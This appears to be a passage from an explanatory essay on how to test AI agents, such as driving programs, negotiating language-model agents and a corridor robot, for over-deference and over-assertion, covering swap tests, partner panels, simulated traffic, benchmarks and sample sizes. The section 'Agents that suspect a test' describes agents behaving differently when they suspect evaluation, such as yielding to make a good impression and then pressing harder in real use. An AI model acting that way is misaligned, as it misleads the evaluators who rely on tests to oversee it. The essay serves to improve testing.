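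*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients, changes a patient's name and gender together, then each separately, while keeping the symptoms and vital signs the same. It excludes cases such as pregnancy, where swapping the gender would make no sense. A driving test for an agent should also exclude swaps that change the facts, such as giving a loaded lorry the stopping distance of a bicycle.

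Both parties' traits can affect an agent's response. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) rewrites each quarrel in four versions, one for each combination of the two people's genders. For two negotiators, the four versions would be both senior, both junior, and one of each in either order. Comparing them shows whether the agent responds to its own title, its opponent's, or the difference between them. The tester can also keep the negotiation transcript fixed, as Li and colleagues did, so that new evidence can't explain a changed answer.

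A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should first run identical prompts twice. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swaps the gender, role or education of simulated survey respondents, measures this noise before interpreting the effects of the swaps. It also warns that one common measure of effect size makes a tiny shift look large if the shift is the same for everyone. Reporting the shift in its original units, such as points, seconds or dollars, avoids this problem.

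The tester should record who ends up worse off as well as who yields. A negotiator might reach as many deals with junior counterparts as with senior ones but give the juniors worse prices.

An agent that always waits would pass every swap test, so the test needs a control that keeps the parties the same but changes which one has the legitimate claim. If the agent behaves the same whether it arrived first or second, it isn't following the arrival rule.

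### Choosing the partners

No single partner can reveal every fault. A useful panel would include at least these, in encounters where neither side has the better claim:

| Partner | What the agent should do | Fault the partner can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | Go | Over-deference |
| Always asserts | Wait | Over-assertion |
| Responds to the agent's movements | Show its intention early, then go if the other slows | Forecasts that leave out the agent's own effect |
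| Learns from past encounters | Avoid teaching it to take every turn | Deference that invites more assertion |
| Sets out to exploit the agent | Protect its share without constant clashes | Giving in to a bully |
| A copy of the agent | Use some difference between them to settle the order | Standstills and repeated clashes |
| A person | Follow the local norm | Habits that work only with programs |

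The opponent-shaping agents of Garcia Segura and colleagues could serve as exploitative partners. Partners should also change their behaviour partway through a game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that language models did well against 240 fixed strategies in a repeated game but adapted to changes less well than people did. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' beliefs responded less and less to new evidence as games went on, so a change in round 15 is a harder test than one in round 3.

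Regret can be misleading when the partner learns. If an agent has waited so often that its partner now always goes, waiting scores −2 and going scores −10. The agent therefore has no regret in any single encounter when it waits, although its own past behaviour caused the problem. The tester should replay the whole sequence with a different agent and compare the totals. Over 200 encounters, an agent that always waits against such a partner loses 400 points. One that clashes 20 times and then gets every turn gains 700, and one that takes turns throughout gains 300. Payoffs alone would favour the agent that clashes, so the tester still has to check whether the agent follows the norm.

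### Self-play, cross-play and replayed traffic

An agent can do well in self-play and badly in cross-play, as the drivers who trained in separate pairs showed. Replay, in which the other vehicles follow recorded human tracks, has a different weakness, because the recorded drivers cannot react. A driver who braked for the original car will brake even if the new car waits, and a driver who kept going will do so even if a real driver would now stop.

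*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how reactive traffic affected the results of four driving programs in 656 pairs of simulated episodes. In the first episode of each pair, the other vehicles replayed a recording. In the second, they could brake for the program's car. Reactive traffic cut the number of episodes with a collision that wasn't the program's fault from 195 to 9. Nearly all of these collisions in replay were rear-end crashes, typically because a recorded car drove into the program's car after it had slowed down. Replay can therefore penalize an agent for being cautious. The number of episodes with an at-fault collision rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance, and the ranking of the four programs stayed the same.

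The rule for assigning fault could miss over-assertion. Under this rule, a program is not at fault when a faster vehicle hits its car from behind, even if the car had just cut in. If the other traffic is reactive, the driver behind may brake in time, leaving no collision to count. A test of assertiveness should therefore also record how hard other drivers have to brake.

Test results can depend heavily on how the simulated traffic behaves. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few cars that followed a simple rule, about half of the episodes changed from collision to no collision or the reverse, although the number of cars changed too. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that cars following this rule respond only to the vehicle ahead and often behave uncooperatively at junctions, where yielding matters most. Its benchmark replaces them with cars that learned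 from recorded traffic. But imitating recordings closely does not guarantee realistic reactions. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that the traffic models that did this best were not always the best at avoiding a car that departed from its recorded behavior.

Even the graphics can affect the result. In *RECAST* (2026), the same driving program avoided collisions in 22% of runs with one way of drawing the other cars and in 63% with another.

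Live tests with people avoid some of these problems but are slow and expensive. The virtual-reality experiment in New York has a good design: every driver meets several cars that look identical but have different driving styles. Measuring how early an outcome becomes predictable, as in the Tsinghua crossing game, can also reveal hesitation that counting who went first would miss.

### Existing test beds

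DeepMind's Melting Pot comes closest to a full partner panel for agents that learn by trial and error. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents may practise in an environment but are then tested there with partners they have never met. The suite now has more than 50 environments, including a version of Chicken, and over 250 test scenarios.

A contest based on Melting Pot shows how a single score can mislead. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed entries from 23 teams in 51 scenarios the organisers had kept back. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require cooperation, and the winner used hard-coded rules for particular environments. Some lower-scoring agents seemed better at certain kinds of cooperation. The score was the average reward of the agents under test, so it did not measure any harm to the other agents.

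*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for language-model agents, with 25 teams. The scenarios included haggling, organising a strike and a reality show in which contestants played Chicken after talking. In some tests most of the group were copies of the agent, and in others the agent joined a group of unfamiliar agents. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Agents did worse when a scenario required them to persuade others or follow a convention.

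All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model that sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Several teams also said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final, which suggests that the teams had tuned them too closely to those scenarios.

Negotiation tests differ in what they reward. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) separates binding offers from conversation, so a tester can calculate what each side gained without interpreting tone. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) scores how well an agent's behaviour matches human bargaining preferences. Scoring agents this way may make them more acceptable to their users, but it could also reward people's habit of conceding too much.

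Liang and Xu's results show why a test suite should count delay. The agents they tested reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and secured 95% of the possible gains before losses from delay. After those losses, they kept only 66%, compared with 96% for a program that bargained according to the theory. The agents took about three rounds on average, while the program took little more than one.

Results from one test suite may not carry over to another. Albayaydh and Zhao cite an attempt to reproduce a negotiation benchmark in which the results depended on the choice of model and settings. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models' cooperation varied by company and by generation. A company that switches to a newer model should therefore test its agent again.

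### Agents that suspect a test

A language-model agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. It might, for example, give way to make a good impression and then press harder in real negotiations. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a character designed to be sceptical remarked that it was getting a "lightning round" of scenarios. It voiced more suspicion than the other characters, so testers should measure suspicion separately for each personality they give an agent. Suspicion also grew during the session because all the prompts came in one conversation. Using fresh conversations would reduce this, but a test with a partner that learns needs a long history.

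*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. If an unusual request would also make an agent suspicious in real use, the test may still represent real use fairly well. The greater concern is an artificial setting, such as a company with no other emails or customers. The study compares test transcripts with records of real use to find where the test settings differ from real ones.

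A tester can run the same encounter in a bare setting and in a realistic one, and compare how often the agent defers. If it defers more in the bare setting, the bare test probably understates how assertive the agent will be in use. An agent may suspect a test without mentioning it, so its silence is only weak evidence that it believes the encounter is real.

### Rare clashes and sample sizes

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* uses a formula for the smallest difference between two agents that a test can reliably detect:

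smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / M].

M is the number of opponents and K is the number of matches against each. ω is the standard deviation, across opponents, of the difference between the agents' scores. σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of each agent's scores against the same opponent. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level.

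If scores run from 0 to 1, ω is 0.1 and both σs are 0.4, a test with 8 opponents and 150 matches against each can detect a difference as small as 0.11. Unlimited matches against the same 8 opponents would lower this only to 0.10, while 32 opponents with 150 matches each would lower it to 0.05. In the paper's data, the benefit of more matches levelled off at about 150.

Measuring the rate of serious clashes takes far more data. If an agent has no clashes in n independent encounters, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a clash. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an agent that clashes in 1 in 1,000 encounters from one that clashes in 2 in 1,000, the tester needs about 23,500 encounters for each agent.

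Testers can save time by concentrating on difficult encounters. Suppose 1% of encounters are ambiguous, 1% of those end in a clash, and clashes hardly ever happen otherwise. Simulating 10,000 ambiguous encounters would produce about 100 clashes, as many as simulating a million encounters chosen at random. But to work out the overall clash rate, the tester needs to know how often ambiguous encounters occur on real streets.

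Near misses are more common than crashes, so counting them gives results faster. But they are less reliable for comparing driving styles, because an assertive car may cause many more near misses per crash than a timid one.

### Monitoring after release

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 400 publications and finds that researchers still mostly evaluate these driving systems in simulation, on curated benchmarks or offline. Tests before release also can't show how people will adapt to an agent once they are familiar with it, so a forecast that was accurate at launch may become too optimistic.

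Companies can quickly detect a change in how often people yield if they record the forecast, the action and the response in every contested encounter. If that rate falls from 80% to 70%, they have an 80% chance of noticing after about 140 encounters. They would take much longer to notice a problem from crash records alone.

When a company updates its software, it could keep the old version in some vehicles for comparison. But if people can't tell the two versions apart, they will respond to the mix of both, so assigning versions by area would give a clearer result. The company should also repeat all its tests, because a change in one place can cause a fault elsewhere, as happened when an update made Waymos drive past school buses.

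### A worked test

Suppose a courier company wants to use a delivery robot in a shared building where one corridor has room for only one vehicle at a time. In a clash, two vehicles enter and one has to back out. The figures are invented, and the payoffs are the same as at the gap.

Before testing, the building's manager decides that whoever arrives first goes first. If two robots arrive together, each may follow its own payoffs, so the threshold for yielding is 62%. With people, the robot must count their losses as much as its own, so the threshold is 88%. The robot passes if its forecasts are within 5 percentage points of the observed rates and its regret is at most 0.3 points against any simulated partner. It must also treat large and small robots alike when they have the same claim.

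The tester first checks the forecasts in simulation by making the robot go in some randomly chosen encounters. Other agents yield 41% of the time when the forecast is about 40%, and 79% of the time when it is about 80%. With 400 encounters in each band, these rates are accurate to within about 5 points, so the forecasts pass.

Next come simultaneous arrivals with partners whose behaviour is fixed:

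| Partner | Best choice | Robot went | Regret per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | Go | 98% | 0.10 |
| Yields 80% of the time | Go | 30% | 1.68 |
| Yields 40% of the time | Wait | 5% | 0.14 |
| Always asserts | Wait | 1% | 0.08 |

The robot defers too often to the partner that yields 80% of the time. Its forecasts for that partner are correct, but it usually waits unless the forecast is above 85%. The engineers find that they entered the payoff for a clash as −30 instead of −10.

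For the swap test, the tester runs each of 400 scenes twice, once with a small robot clearly arriving first and once with a large one. The courier's robot takes the small robot's turn in 88 scenes (22%) and the large robot's in 24 (6%). It goes ahead of only the small robot in 70 scenes and only the large one in 6, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the other robot gives way each time, it loses 7 points per lost turn, which averages 1.54 points per scene for small robots and 0.42 for large ones.

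The robot has correctly learned that small robots usually give way, but it shouldn't use that forecast to take their turn. Correcting only the clash payoff would lower the robot's threshold and let it push in more often. The engineers therefore make it follow arrival order before it compares payoffs. Then they correct the clash payoff. The robot passes both tests when the tester repeats them.

When two copies arrive together, they still often both wait or both enter. The engineers add a rule that the robot leaving the building goes first, which settles the order when the two meet head-on.

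Finally, 20 staff members, each pushing a trolley, meet the robot 10 times each. The person and the robot arrive at the same time, and the tester has the robot go every time. The staff yield in 148 of the 200 encounters (74%). The same person tends to behave similarly each time, so these encounters might be worth only about 70 independent ones, which gives a range of roughly 64–84%. The whole range is below 88%, so the robot should wait for people who arrive when it does, although it would go if they were robots.

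The tester approves the robot on two conditions. The robot must wait when it and a person arrive at the same time, and the company must record every contested encounter. If the rate at which other robots yield falls towards 62%, or people start to leave the robot stuck at the corridor, the company must repeat the tests.
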